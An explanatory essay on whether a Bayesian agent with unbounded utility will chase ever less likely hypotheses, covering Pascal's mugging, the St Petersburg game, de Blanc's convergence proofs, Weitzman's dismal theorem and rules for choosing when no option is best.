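# Will an agent with a bad prior chase ever less likely hypotheses that promise ever larger rewards?

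## The question and the ideas it needs

In decision theory, a Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses about the world, updates them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is probability times reward, added up over all the hypotheses. A hypothesis can therefore influence the agent's choice either by being likely or by promising a large reward. If the promised rewards grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the agent seems bound to pass over likely hypotheses for unlikely ones, and then those for still less likely ones, without end. Or it might stake everything on a single wild speculation. Whether an agent does either of these things depends on its prior, utility function, options and decision rule.

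### Hypotheses, priors and expected utility

A hypothesis here means a complete account of how the world might be, including the reward each action would bring. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and rewards here are amounts of utility, not money. Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, but a second million units of utility is by definition worth exactly as much as the first.

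The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The two hypotheses are rain (probability 0.6) and no rain (0.4). Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in either case, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

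Evidence can reverse this choice. Suppose the walker's prior also covers the morning sky: 0.48 for an overcast morning and then rain, 0.12 for clear and then rain, 0.16 for overcast and then dry, and 0.24 for clear and then dry. The morning turns out clear. The standard Bayesian rule for updating on this is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it in two steps: the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts becomes zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the remaining 0.12 and 0.24 become 1/3 and 2/3. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7, so the walker leaves it at home. Scaling preserves the one-to-two ratio between the remaining probabilities. If two hypotheses predict the same observations equally well, those observations can't change the odds between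 them.

Now suppose the odds are as they were originally, but a dry walk with free hands is worth 1,000 instead of 10. The walker would leave the umbrella behind for any chance of dry weather above 1 in 200. If the dry walk were worth a million, any chance above 1 in 200,000 would be enough. This is reasonable so far, and people wear seat belts for much the same reason. The difficulty comes when rewards have no ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility theory, separates two ways this can happen. A single outcome may have infinite utility, as heaven does in Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God at any odds above zero. Or every outcome may have finite utility, with no upper limit on how large those utilities can be.

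### Pascal's mugging

The modern form of the puzzle uses only finite rewards and comes from a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The post considers an agent with a universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of program halves the probability, but the reward that a program describes can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

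Yudkowsky's examples use up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced for very large integers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, which gives 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra arrow makes the program ten bits longer and so divides the probability by 1,024. Going from one arrow to two multiplies the number by about 282 billion, and going from two to three gives a number with too many digits to fit in the universe.

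The mugger in the post demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky grants that a program describing such powers would be much longer than the English phrase suggests, and the probability correspondingly smaller. This makes no difference, because even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

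The reply that paying might just as well kill those people as save them works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. With stakes this large, any remaining difference in probability outweighs everything else the agent cares about. One commenter on the post suggested that such a difference is likely because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than conclude that one should pay the mugger, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory resolution. He worried that an AI running on this recipe would have only the calculation, whereas a person dismisses the mugger through some instinct that nobody has formalised.

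Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a three-page dialogue for the philosophy journal *Analysis*, with far smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with more. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises to bring back 2,000 times what the wallet holds, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

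So the mugger offers happy days of life instead of money. Each extra happy day adds the same utility for Pascal, without limit. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) to such powers existing, and 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16) to the mugger having them and using them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day, or 1 Util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair bet (10^16 × 1/10^16 − 1 = 0). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected profit of 10^18 × 1/10^16 − 1 = 99 Utils, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

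Pascal had a decent defence while he and the mugger were talking about money, because he gave larger promises lower probabilities. He gave up that defence when he agreed to one probability for every promise, whatever its size. The mugger then only had to name a big enough figure. If Pascal had made his probability a hundred times lower for the promise that was a hundred times larger, the final offer would have been worth no more to him than the fair bet. On the whole, the universal prior gives larger promises lower probabilities, but Yudkowsky's arrows give reason to fear that it doesn't lower them nearly enough.

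### Two ways for a prior to be bad

Pascal's probabilities break no rule of Bayesian reasoning. The core rules require that probabilities be non-negative, add up properly, and change by conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, while objective Bayesians also require some freedom from bias. So a prior can be bad without being incoherent, and there are two different ways to have a bad prior.

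Whether a prior gives extravagant promises too much probability depends on the agent's utility function. An agent that shares Pascal's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, but values no outcome at more than a million Utils, would value the mugger's promise at no more than a ten-billionth of a Util and keep its wallet. Pascal gives up his wallet at the same odds only because his utility function is unbounded.

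A prior can also favour one arbitrary hypothesis so strongly that evidence cannot correct it, even when no reward is large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed an example they call the dogmatic prior, in which every reward lies between 0 and 1. Under the favoured hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to a certain routine, but any departure brings zero reward for ever. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.9, the routine yields 0.2, and an untried alternative would yield 1 if the hypothesis is false. The alternative's expected reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so the agent keeps to its routine. While it does so, it sees the same things whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the agent never finds out what the alternative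 would yield. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the agent leaves the routine only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it.

Either sort of bad prior can be sensible for prediction. A forecaster who gives the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion will make almost the same forecasts as one who gives it zero, because such an unlikely hypothesis hardly affects what he expects to see. The difference matters only when someone multiplies the probability by a promised reward of 10^18. Leike and Hutter make a related contrast between prediction and action precise. A universal prior depends on the machine that runs the programs, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. When an agent predicts a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. There is no such guarantee when the agent chooses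 actions, and a bad choice of machine can keep it following almost any routine. Even then, the agent learns to predict the results of its routine, but not the results of actions it never tries. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will choose well.

### A running example and four possible answers

The later checks use a case simple enough to compute. There are infinitely many hypotheses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis n has probability 1/2^n and carries a reward of R(n). The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they sum to 1. In the simplest version, the agent must back a single hypothesis. If it backs hypothesis n, it receives R(n) if that hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is R(n)/2^n. Hypothesis 10 has a probability of 1/1,024, so backing it beats a sure reward of 1 only if R(10) is greater than 1,024. What the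 agent does depends on R, and there are four possible answers.

The agent may behave in an ordinary way. If R(n) = n, backing hypotheses 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25, and the value keeps falling for later hypotheses, so the agent backs one of the two most likely.

Another possibility is unlimited descent, in which the agent always prefers some less likely hypothesis with a larger reward. If R(n) = 3^n, the figures are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, each one and a half times the last, so the next hypothesis is always better. In a forum post, *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter (2015) pictured such an agent making bets with muggers and worshipping various religions until its resources ran out.

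Fixation is a pursuit that ends, but on a bad hypothesis. Suppose every reward is 1 except R(40), which is 10^15. Hypothesis 40 has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion, yet backing it has an expected reward of about 909, while backing any other hypothesis has an expected reward of at most 0.5. The agent therefore gives everything to hypothesis 40 and has no reason to look further down the list.

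The last possibility is that the theory does not determine a choice. The payoff of a real action seldom depends on only one hypothesis, so suppose that an action pays 3^n if hypothesis n is true, for every n. Its expected utility is 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 and so on. This sum is divergent, meaning that it does not approach a finite value as more terms are added. If every available action is like this, expected utility cannot rank them. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that this can happen under quite general conditions. An agent with a universal prior and an unbounded, computable utility function over what it perceives has, in his words, "no way to choose between policies using expected utility".

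Divergent sums are a different problem from unlimited descent, though the two are easy to confuse. Houshalter confuses them, moving within a few lines from ever less probable hypotheses to sums that fail to converge. In an unlimited descent, every option has a definite value and a place in the ranking, and the only problem is that no option is best. There is no ranking when the sums diverge, so anyone who predicts that the agent will then chase long shots is adding an assumption about how it behaves when its theory fails, and that assumption may be wrong.

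Which answer fits a given agent depends first on how fast rewards grow compared with how fast probabilities fall. If rewards grow slowly enough, descent and divergence are impossible, though fixation isn't. If they grow too fast, the questions are whether any option is best and what the agent will do if none is. The next step is to check for infinite rewards, since one of these outweighs every finite reward at any probability above zero. The remaining questions are how the agent divides its effort, since few agents have to stake everything on a single hypothesis, and then whether evidence would end the pursuit. Repairs are worth considering only after these questions are answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits expected utility theory into a probability function, a utility function and a rule for combining them, and a repair can change any of the three.

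## Compare the growth of reward with the fall of probability

The first thing to check is whether the sums that give an agent's expected utilities converge, meaning that they settle on a finite number. If the sum for an action converges, the action has a definite value, and hypotheses far enough down the list add almost nothing to it.

In the running example, each step down the list halves the probability, so the result depends on whether the reward grows by less than a factor of two at each step. Suppose an action pays 1.5^n if hypothesis n is true. The terms of its expected reward are 0.75^n, or 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, and they sum to 3. The rewards grow without limit (the reward is about 11 million under hypothesis 40), yet all the hypotheses after the twentieth together add less than 0.01. If the action pays 2^n, every term is 1 and the total grows without limit. If it pays 3^n, as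 in the earlier example of a divergent sum, the terms themselves grow, reaching about 58 at n = 10 and 3,325 at n = 20.

| Reward R(n) | Term at n = 10 | Term at n = 20 | Total after 10 terms | Total after 20 terms | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5^n | 0.056 | 0.003 | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 2^n/n | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 3.60 | none |
| 2^n | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 3^n | 57.7 | 3,325 | 170 | 9,973 | none |

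The reward 2^n/n in the table shows that a sum can diverge even when its terms shrink towards zero. Its terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total passes 10 after 12,367 terms and eventually passes any other number too. After ten terms, the total is close to the one for 1.5^n, which converges. Adding up the first few terms, or even the first million, therefore can't show whether a sum converges. That depends on how the terms behave from some point onwards. In this example, the sum converges if the growth factor of the reward eventually stays below some fixed number less than 2, such as 1.99. It diverges if the reward at least doubles at every step. Cases in between, like 2^n/n, need separate analysis.

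With the same reward, expected value can diverge even when the agent doesn't chase ever less likely hypotheses. An agent that must back a single hypothesis would value hypothesis 1 at 1, hypothesis 2 at 1/2 and hypothesis 3 at 1/3, so it would back hypothesis 1, the most likely one. But an action that gives a reward of 2^n/n when hypothesis n is true, for every n, has no finite expected value, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

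When an action can bring losses as well as gains, the total can depend on the order in which the terms are added. Suppose the action gains 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The terms are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and in that order the total approaches 0.69. With two losses after each gain, the same terms approach a total of 0.35. Hypotheses have no natural order, so neither number can be the value of the action. The check should therefore be whether the sizes of the terms, ignoring their signs, have a finite sum.

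### The St Petersburg game

The case in which every term is 1 has been famous since the eighteenth century. Nicolas Bernoulli described a version of it in a letter of 1713, and his cousin Daniel analysed it in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, but Daniel Bernoulli remarked that any sensible man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

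His explanation was that money has diminishing value. If the utility of a sum of money is its logarithm, then winning 2^n ducats is worth about 0.69n, and the expected utility of the game is about 1.39, the same as for a sure 4 ducats. This works only for the original game. The mathematician Karl Menger later pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize is e^(2^n) ducats, its logarithmic utility is 2^n, and every term in the expected utility is 1 again. The same method works against any utility function that has no upper bound, however slowly it grows.

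Another reply is that no casino could pay the larger prizes, which makes the game's expected value finite. A casino backed by the whole world's yearly output, about 84 trillion dollars in 2020, could offer a dollar version worth only about 46 dollars. But this value depends entirely on where the money runs out. The dependence is worse when rewards triple from one hypothesis to the next. An agent that stops adding after 20 hypotheses values the action at 9,973, and including one more raises the value to 14,961. Any program on a real computer adds finitely many terms, so it gets a finite answer even when the full sum diverges, but that answer mostly reflects where the program stopped.

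### Ordinary statistics can fail the check

Divergence doesn't require a casino with unlimited funds, or a mugger. It can come from a textbook model of investment returns.

Let Y be the logarithm of the factor by which an investment multiplies the investor's money. If Y has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the expected factor is e^(m + v/2). With m = 0.05 and v = 0.04, it is e^0.07, an expected gain of about 7 percent. In practice, the investor doesn't know v and has to learn it from past returns. The usual prior is conjugate, which means it keeps the same mathematical form after each update. For the variance of a normal distribution, its density falls like a power of v when v is large, for example 1/v^5.

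To predict the next return, the investor averages e^(m + v/2) over all the values v might have. The probability of a large v falls only as a power of v, such as 1/v^5, and e^(v/2) eventually outgrows any power of v, so the average is infinite. More data raise the power, which might go from 5 to 50 or 500, but no finite number of observations makes the probability fall exponentially.

The predicted log return, y, has a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with fatter tails. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses a version whose density far out in the tail falls like 1/|y|^(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k depends on the prior. With n = 100, k = 1 and constants left out, the density times the payoff is e^y/y^101. This product shrinks until y = 101, where it is below 10^−158, then grows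 and passes 1 at about y = 655. A log return of 655 would multiply the investor's money by roughly 10^284. So the infinite mean comes from gains that nobody has seen and nobody could pay, and a hundred ordinary returns can't rule them out.

Money isn't utility, and a cautious investor cares more about losses than about fantastic gains. Economists often describe this caution with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which consumption c has utility c^(1−α)/(1−α) and a higher α means more aversion to risk. With α = 2, the utility is −1/c, which never rises above zero but falls without limit as c approaches zero. Consumption of 1 has a utility of −1, and consumption of 0.01 has a utility of −100.

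Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, found that the existence of expected utility in this setting is "fragile" because a change in the distribution or in the prior information can remove it. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, summarised the examples. If the logarithm of consumption is normal and the agent knows its mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every α. If the agent has to learn both by Bayesian updating, expected utility is minus infinity for every α above 1. It remains finite for logarithmic utility, the case α = 1, which depends only on the average of Y, not of an exponential.

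The problem arises because the variance is unknown. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) noted in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* that expected utility can remain finite under Bayesian learning. For example, if the agent knows the variance and has a normal prior for the mean, its prediction is also normal and its expected utility is finite. They proposed describing log consumption by a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which can have fairly fat tails but still falls fast enough for every expectation to exist. They fitted this density and a Student's t-distribution to 598 months of growth in US consumer spending. Expected utility exists for the fitted polynomial density at any value of α, but for the Student's t only when α = 1. Statistical tests often can't tell such distributions apart, so the data may not settle whether an agent's expected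 utility exists.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman popularized this problem by applying it to climate change. His agent decides how much consumption to give up today for one extra guaranteed unit two centuries from now. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra unit across all the futures the agent considers possible. An extra unit matters most in futures where people have almost nothing. With α = 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen to 1 percent of today's level.

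Weitzman assumed that the agent doesn't know the scale of possible shocks and learns about it from a finite number of observations. The probability of a disaster then falls as a power of its scale, while the marginal utility of consumption after the disaster rises exponentially. To keep average marginal utility finite, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and tied it to λ, the amount a society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction, in multiples of current consumption per person. With α = 2, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 lowers the floor from about 1 percent of present consumption to about 0.1 percent, and raises the highest possible marginal utility from about 10,000 to about a million. By the dismal theorem, the agent's willingness to pay for a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, whatever the number of observations.

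If the floor stays fixed, enough data will bring the answer close to its true value. But for any fixed amount of data, a lower floor can make the answer arbitrarily large. Weitzman therefore regarded the infinity as a symptom. Cutting off the distribution, limiting the utility function or choosing a prior with a much thinner tail removes the infinity, but leaves a large number that depends on the cut-off. The finite casino has the same difficulty, but the cut-off is much harder to find here.

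Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that utility has no lower bound. Suppose an asteroid had a tiny chance of reducing consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost ten trillion dollars. An agent with CRRA utility and α above 1 would pay even if the probability were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, since societies tolerate very small risks of ruin when the cost of preventing them is enormous.

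He also showed that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying by the utility gives c^(k+1−α), apart from sign and constants, and the total near zero is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α. Expected utility is therefore finite with k = 3 and α = 2, but not with k = 1 and α = 3.5. Expected marginal utility is finite only under the slightly stricter condition that k + 1 is greater than α.

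Nordhaus then estimated the exponent k from ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a value of about 4.2 for declines of more than about 15 percent and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent, although the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that α would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to diverge, which is higher than economists normally find.

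This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Nordhaus's power law describes the level of consumption, as he points out, while Weitzman's describes its logarithm. A power law in the logarithm makes consumption extremely close to zero much more likely, so expected utility diverges for every α above 1. No country in Nordhaus's data came close enough to zero consumption to show which power law holds there. His stronger argument is about the assumptions, since a floor on the agent's utility prevents this divergence under either power law.

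Nordhaus also pointed out that the dismal theorem contains no policies, which matters for any agent comparing options. If an asteroid impact had an infinite expected cost and no available policy could prevent it, the cost would be the same under every policy and drop out of the comparison. Two actions can therefore both fail the convergence check while the difference between them is finite. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies.

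### How the universal prior makes large rewards cheap

In the statistical cases, a modest change to the prior, such as a limit on the variance, restores a finite answer. The universal prior is much harder to fix.

Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964. If a computer receives random bits from coin tosses until they make up a complete program, a particular program of 10 bits has a probability of 1/2^10, and each extra bit halves the probability. The rules of the programming language ensure that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so these probabilities never add up to more than 1. The probability of a hypothesis is the total for all the programs that generate it. Every computable hypothesis has at least one such program, so its probability is above zero.

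A short program can describe an enormous reward, as in Yudkowsky's up-arrow example. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished online note, gives an example for an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of happy lives. A program first reproduces everything the agent has observed so far from a stored list. It then computes m↑↑↑m for some number m and simulates that many long, happy lives. Everything except m takes a fixed number of bits, C. Writing down m takes about log₂ m bits, so the hypothesis has a probability of roughly 2^(−C)/m.

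C would be huge, since it includes all the agent's observations. Suppose it were a trillion bits. At m = 3 the program promises 3↑↑↑3 lives, which is a tower of threes, and a tower of just four threes is enough to make up for a trillion halvings of the probability. The terms keep growing as m increases, so the sum diverges. More evidence doesn't prevent this, because a program with a longer stored list would fit that evidence too. C would then be larger, but still the same for every m.

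This example relies on one particular utility function, but Peter de Blanc proved that every computable, unbounded utility function fails the check, even if its returns diminish sharply.

### De Blanc's proof

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input and gets some utility from the output the environment returns. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k.

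The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the prior must give positive probability to every computable function that fits the inputs tried so far, and a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities must be computable from the number of the function's program. (Programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on because each is a finite string of symbols.) The universal prior satisfies this because each hypothesis has a minimum probability set by the length of a program that computes it. Second, the absolute value of the utility must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded computable utility function meets this condition, because its own absolute value can serve as the lower bound.

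De Blanc first defines a function B, where B(x) is the largest output that any program numbered from 0 to x produces on the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B resembles the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 to measure how much a program of a given size can do before it halts. No program can compute B, because there is no general method for identifying the programs that never finish.

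For every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose instead that B(x) were greater than f(x) for only finitely many x, for some computable f. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 allows a program to use its own number in its calculations, so there is a program, numbered p, that outputs F(p) whatever its input. This program is one of those numbered from 0 to p, so B(p) must be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

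De Blanc next turns large numbers into large rewards. He defines a mechanical procedure, G, that rewrites any program as a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis looks up the known outputs in a table, so it fits the evidence perfectly. For any other input, it runs the original program on k to get a number, say a million, then searches the possible outputs and returns the first one it finds whose utility is at least a million in absolute value. The search always ends because the utility has no limit. If the utility function grows very slowly, the search takes longer, but the reward still reaches the target.

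Applying G to the programs numbered from 0 to x produces hypotheses, each with a lower bound on its probability. To compare the rewards with these probabilities, let q(x) be 1 divided by the smallest bound, rounded up. If the smallest bound is 1 in 10^400, for example, then q(x) is 10^400. Since G and the lower bounds are computable, q is computable, so B must exceed q(x) for infinitely many x.

Whenever B(x) is at least q(x), some program numbered no higher than x outputs B(x), and G turns it into a hypothesis that promises utility of size at least B(x). This hypothesis has probability at least 1/q(x), so its probability times the size of its utility is at least 1. This happens for infinitely many x, so the sum contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and cannot converge.

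De Blanc showed that, for an agent with a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The "if" direction holds because a bounded utility function always has a convergent expectation.

The proof covers many priors besides the universal one. A prior might give program number i a weight of 1/2^i. Program number one million can be written in about 20 bits, so a universal prior might halve its weight about 20 times, while this prior halves it a million times. The sum still diverges. Any rate of decline that a program can compute from the program number alone is too slow to prevent this, because B grows faster. The proof fails for a prior only if its probabilities fall so fast for some hypotheses that they have no computable lower bound. Penalties tied to the size of the promised reward can do this, and the section on repairs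 returns to them.

The proof shows that no input the agent hasn't tried has a finite expected utility. It doesn't show that the agent will chase any particular promised reward, because the hypotheses that G produces give the same output for every untried input. They promise vast rewards but give the agent no reason to prefer one new input to another.

### Agents that act over time

In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the result from an agent that chooses one input to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a perception, which may depend on everything it has done so far. The agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action given the history, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

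The proof is similar, but the procedure now looks for a finite string of perceptions that guarantees a high utility whatever comes later, instead of a single output with a high utility. It then builds an environment that delivers this string after the history the agent has seen. If utility has no upper limit that a program could verify in this way, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If utility has no such lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If it has neither limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

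Evidence makes matters slightly worse. Each of these environments assigns probability 1 to the agent's history, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is at least as high as its prior.

As in the earlier proof, the environments pay out regardless of what the agent does, so their contributions cancel when the agent compares two policies, as the unpreventable asteroid did in Nordhaus's example. But the contributions of other environments don't cancel. For every environment that delivers a jackpot unconditionally, there is a slightly longer program that delivers it only if the agent's next action is a₁, and another that delivers it only if the next action is a₂. The same reasoning about B and q applies to these programs. The difference in value between a policy that starts with a₁ and one that starts with a₂ therefore contains infinitely many large positive and negative terms.

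De Blanc listed several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to drop the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he considered perhaps the most questionable part of the argument. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The theorem doesn't apply if utility depends on something else, although he thought a similar argument might work for some other kinds of utility function. Another option is to exclude some computable environments from the agent's hypotheses. The simplest, in his view, is to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

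A utility function that no program can compute can also keep an agent from chasing ever less likely rewards. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. This utility has no upper limit, but high values are always improbable, because a sequence with a complexity of a million bits can come only from an environment and policy that together take about a million bits to describe. A short program can't get around this by searching for a sequence of high complexity, because the program would itself be a short description of any sequence it found, so that sequence's complexity would be low.

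How well this works depends on the prior. Under de Blanc's sample prior, which uses weights of 1/2^i, the expected complexity is finite. Under the standard universal prior, where each extra bit only halves the probability, the average program length and the expected complexity are both infinite. An unbounded utility function can still have a finite expectation under that prior, but it has to grow even more slowly, at a rate no program can compute.

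### When unbounded utility does no harm

Unbounded utility isn't enough to cause divergence. Divergence depends on whether the utility function is integrable under the agent's probabilities, meaning that the sum of probability times the size of the utility is finite. For example, the reward 1.5^n is unbounded but integrable when hypothesis n has a probability of 1/2^n.

This property is fairly robust. If an agent is unsure which of two priors to use, and the utility function is integrable under both, it is also integrable under any weighted average of them. It also stays integrable when the agent updates on an observation to which it had given positive probability. Suppose the sum was 3 and new evidence eliminates hypotheses with a total probability of 0.9. The agent then multiplies each remaining probability by ten, so the new sum is at most 30.

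A universal prior makes integrability impossible for any unbounded computable utility function, and this can be shown without the function B. A program can play the St Petersburg game. It uses random bits as coin tosses to arrive at the number n with probability 1/2^n, then searches the possible outcomes until it finds one whose utility has a size of at least 2^n, and produces that outcome. The program can run this search because the utility function is computable, and the search always succeeds because the function is unbounded. A universal prior gives the program some positive probability, perhaps 1/2^1000, so the agent's sum contains the terms of the St Petersburg game, each multiplied by 1/2^1000. The sizes of any 2^1000 of these terms add up to at least 1, and there are infinitely many terms, so the total is infinite.

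## Work out what the agent does when no option is best

When rewards grow too fast, an agent may have no best option. This can happen because it has infinitely many options, as in the running example with R(n) = 3^n, where each bet is worth more than the one before, or because the expected utilities of its options diverge. Expected utility theory does not prescribe an endless chase in either case.

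In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham states the usual rule that an act is permissible if no available act has a higher expected utility. On the endless menu, this rule forbids every bet, since a better one is always available. If two actions both have infinite expected utility, or both have undefined expected utility, the rule permits either. It does not require an agent to start with likely hypotheses and then move on to less likely ones.

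### An endless menu

This problem can arise without long shots. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) describes an agent that is certain to receive whatever whole number of dollars it names, and that values each dollar equally. There is no largest whole number, so whatever the agent names, it could have done better.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. In their example, God offers an agent any finite lifespan it asks for. If the utility of a longer life keeps rising towards a ceiling, it is useful to advise the agent to name a very large number, because that brings it close to the ceiling. If every extra year adds the same utility, that advice doesn't help, because there is no ceiling to approach. The options can then only be ranked, with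 two years better than one, for example.

Meacham proposes that when no act is best and expected utility has no upper limit, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility reaches some large threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 100 would permit acting on hypothesis 12, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096, or any later hypothesis. A threshold of a million would permit nothing before hypothesis 35, which has a probability of about 1 in 34 billion. An agent following this rule does stop, but how improbable a hypothesis it settles on depends on the threshold, which expected utility theory doesn't supply.

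### An agent that counts only some hypotheses

A real agent can examine only finitely many hypotheses before it acts. If it considers only the first N and R(n) = 3^n, it always bets on hypothesis N, the least likely of these. When N = 40, that hypothesis has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion, and the bet's expected reward is about 11 million.

If N is fixed, the agent stays with hypothesis N, which is fixation. It descends only if N keeps growing, for example because the agent gets more time or a faster computer. An agent that examined one more hypothesis each day would switch hypotheses daily, and if each took a week to pursue, it would never finish any.

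With a universal prior, the descent would probably be much less regular. Most additional programs don't promise unusually large rewards for their length, so the agent could examine a great many without changing its choice. Then it might find one whose promised reward far more than makes up for its low probability, and switch at once. An observer could therefore easily think the descent had ended when it had only paused.

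Truncation doesn't always produce a descent, either. Suppose that when hypothesis n is true, action A gives a reward of 3^n if n is odd, and action B gives that reward if n is even. An agent that counts four hypotheses values A at 4.9 and B at 7.3, so it chooses B. If it counts five, A's value rises to 12.5 and B's stays at 7.3, so it chooses A, and each further hypothesis reverses the choice again.

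### Comparing actions whose sums diverge

Sometimes an agent can choose sensibly between two actions even though both have infinite expected utility. Suppose action A gives a utility of 2 under hypothesis 1, and ten times more with each successive hypothesis. Action B gives 1 under hypothesis 1, and five times more with each successive hypothesis. If the hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the terms in A's expected utility are 1, 5, 25 and so on, while those in B's are 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 and so on. Both sums are infinite, but the agent can still choose A because it gives more utility than B under every hypothesis.

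The agent can reach this verdict using relative expectation theory, which Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008. As Meacham presents it, the agent takes the difference between the two options' rewards under each hypothesis, multiplies it by the hypothesis's probability, and sums the results. He illustrates it with the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game played with the same coin. Both games have infinite expected utility, but every difference is 1, so the Petrograd game is worth exactly one unit more.

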